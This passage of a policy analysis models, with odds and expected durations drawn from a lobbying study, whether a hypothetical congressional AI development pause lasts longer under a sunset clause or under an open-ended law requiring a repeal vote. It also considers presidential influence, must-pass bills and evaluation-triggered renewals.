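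The president's position changes these figures more than anything else. The 98-issue models express its effect in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A poor defender with a 76 percent chance of success has odds of about 3.2. When the administration pushes for change, the models multiply those odds by about 0.045, lowering them to 0.14, or a 12 percent chance. The probabilities the study reported for typical defenders imply a slightly smaller effect, which would leave the poor defender with a 15 percent chance.

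The same method produces the other figures in this table.

| President's position | Pause survives a Congress under a lift vote | Congress renews an expiring pause |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 68–76% | 6–17% |
| Wants the pause to continue | 91–94% | 53–59% |
| Wants the pause to end | 12–15% | 3–4% |

The ending rule matters most when the president does not get involved. When the president actively wants the pause to end, the rule makes a difference of only about ten percentage points, because the pause usually ends regardless.

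That is probably too pessimistic about a vote to lift the pause, because administrations in the study did not need Congress to alter some of the policies they opposed. Ending a pause written into law would still take 60 senators.

Supporters who accept a sunset should therefore consider the date carefully. A four-year pause signed in March 2029 would expire in March 2033, about two months after the next inauguration. If a president who favored the pause lost to one who opposed it, its chance of renewal would fall from more than half to about 4 percent. With an expiry date in late 2032, supporters would know that the president who signed the law would still hold the veto. Congress would be voting on renewal during or just after an election campaign, which could help or hurt its chances.

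### Other changes to the assumptions

| Assumption | Years with a lift vote | Years with a sunset | Increase in the chance of enactment needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, 12% chance of renewal | 5.2 | 3.7 | 40% |
| Industry divided, so the sides are evenly matched | 6.1 | 4.2 | 46% |
| Pause becomes safer after its first Congress | 5.7 | 3.8 | 52% |
| Opponents wait for the expiry date | 5.2 | 4.5 | 17% |
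| Opponents can use must-pass bills | 3.8 | 3.2 | 18% |
| Supporters can use must-pass bills | 5.2 | 5.7 | None |

If the industry is divided, the pause lasts longer under both rules, but the gap between the rules hardly changes. With evenly matched sides, the pause has about an 82 percent chance of surviving each Congress under a lift vote and an 18 percent chance of renewal under a sunset. Evenly matched sides may be closer to the real balance of resources than the starting case, because Anthropic has paid for much of the campaign for stronger AI rules.

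The starting case also assumes that the pause has the same chance of surviving every Congress, whatever happened in the last one. In the 98-issue study, existing policy survived the first two years on 69 percent of issues, and on 85 percent of those, it also survived the next two. If the pause had a 72 percent chance of surviving its first Congress and an 85 percent chance of surviving each later one, a lift vote would give 5.7 years of pause.

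Hostile conditions could also persist, since a hostile president normally stays in office for at least two Congresses. If some pauses face friendly conditions throughout and others face hostile ones, more pauses will last the full eight years than the simple formula implies. Supporters shouldn't take much comfort from this, because they couldn't know in advance which conditions their pause would face.

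The assumption about early repeal favors a lift vote. In the starting case, opponents attack a pause with a sunset just as hard in its first Congress as they would attack an open-ended one. Gersen expects opponents of a short-lived law to wait for it to expire. If they always waited, supporters would get four years for certain and another four with probability *r*, or 4 + 4*r* years on average. The sunset would then outlast the lift vote on average if the chance of renewal were above about 31 percent. AI companies might not wait four years, which is a very long time in their industry, but they could plausibly wait out a two-year sunset.

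Must-pass bills can favor either side. If a committee regularly put the renewal in a spending bill, and renewal had a 90 percent chance of passing each time, the pause would last an expected 5.7 years with a sunset, half a year longer than with a lift vote. The offshore drilling ban lasted through 26 renewals this way. But if the companies could get repeal into such a bill, the pause's chance of surviving each Congress under a lift vote might fall to 50 percent. Its expected duration would then drop to 3.8 years, and supporters would give up much less time by accepting a sunset.

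Underhill and Ayres describe a type of sunset that could reduce the problem of renewal. A law could expire after four years unless an evaluation found that it was still needed, in which case it would stay in force without a vote. Suppose the evaluation had an even chance of supporting the pause. If it did, opponents would have to repeal the pause, which would have a 72 percent chance of surviving. If it did not, supporters would have to renew the pause, with a 12 percent chance of success. The pause's combined chance of continuing is 42 percent, which gives 4.5 years and cuts the break-even increase to 17 percent. Companies would then have a strong reason to lobby whoever did the evaluation.

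These totals count a pause as over once opponents win any change, but some changes would only weaken it. Only 17 of the 30 policy changes in the study's first two years were significant. If only significant changes ended the pause, its chance of surviving each Congress under a lift vote would rise from 72 to 84 percent, and its expected life would rise to 6.3 years. For part of that time, it might exempt so many models that supporters would hardly consider it a pause. Renewals have the same problem, because the 17 percent chance for poor challengers also includes small wins, such as a renewal that covers fewer models.

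### Whether the extra years are worth having

Keeping the pause in force longer is a benefit only if it is still justified. In the starting case, a lift vote adds about a year and a half. Let *w* be the chance that the pause is still justified during that time, *B* the good done by a justified year, and *C* the harm done by an unjustified year. The extra time is worth having when *w* is greater than *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*). If the benefit and the harm are equal, *w* must be above one half. If the benefit is three times the harm, *w* only has to be above one quarter.

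People who think AI could cause a catastrophe will set *B* very high, while those who expect it to cure diseases soon will set *C* high. The calculation can't settle that disagreement, but it shows why the two groups would want different ending rules even if they agreed about the politics.

*Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) argues that Congress should use sunsets for national security powers because they force it to reconsider the balance between security and liberty. A sunset would be especially attractive for an AI pause if Congress renewed the pause mainly when it was still needed.

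Suppose renewal had a 70 percent chance when the pause was justified and a 10 percent chance when it wasn't, while survival under a lift vote stayed at 72 percent in both cases. Between the fifth and eighth years, the pause would last an average of 1.8 years with a lift vote, whether or not it was justified. With the sunset, it would last an average of 1.7 years if justified and about three months if not. Under those assumptions, the sunset would be clearly better.

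But Congress would have to be much better at judging the pause at renewal than at any other time. Underhill and Ayres cite earlier research suggesting that sunsets may do little to make legislators find out whether a law has worked. Kysar also doubts that sunsets give Congress better information. If renewal depended mostly on who controlled Congress and the White House, the sunset would end justified and unjustified pauses at about the same rate.
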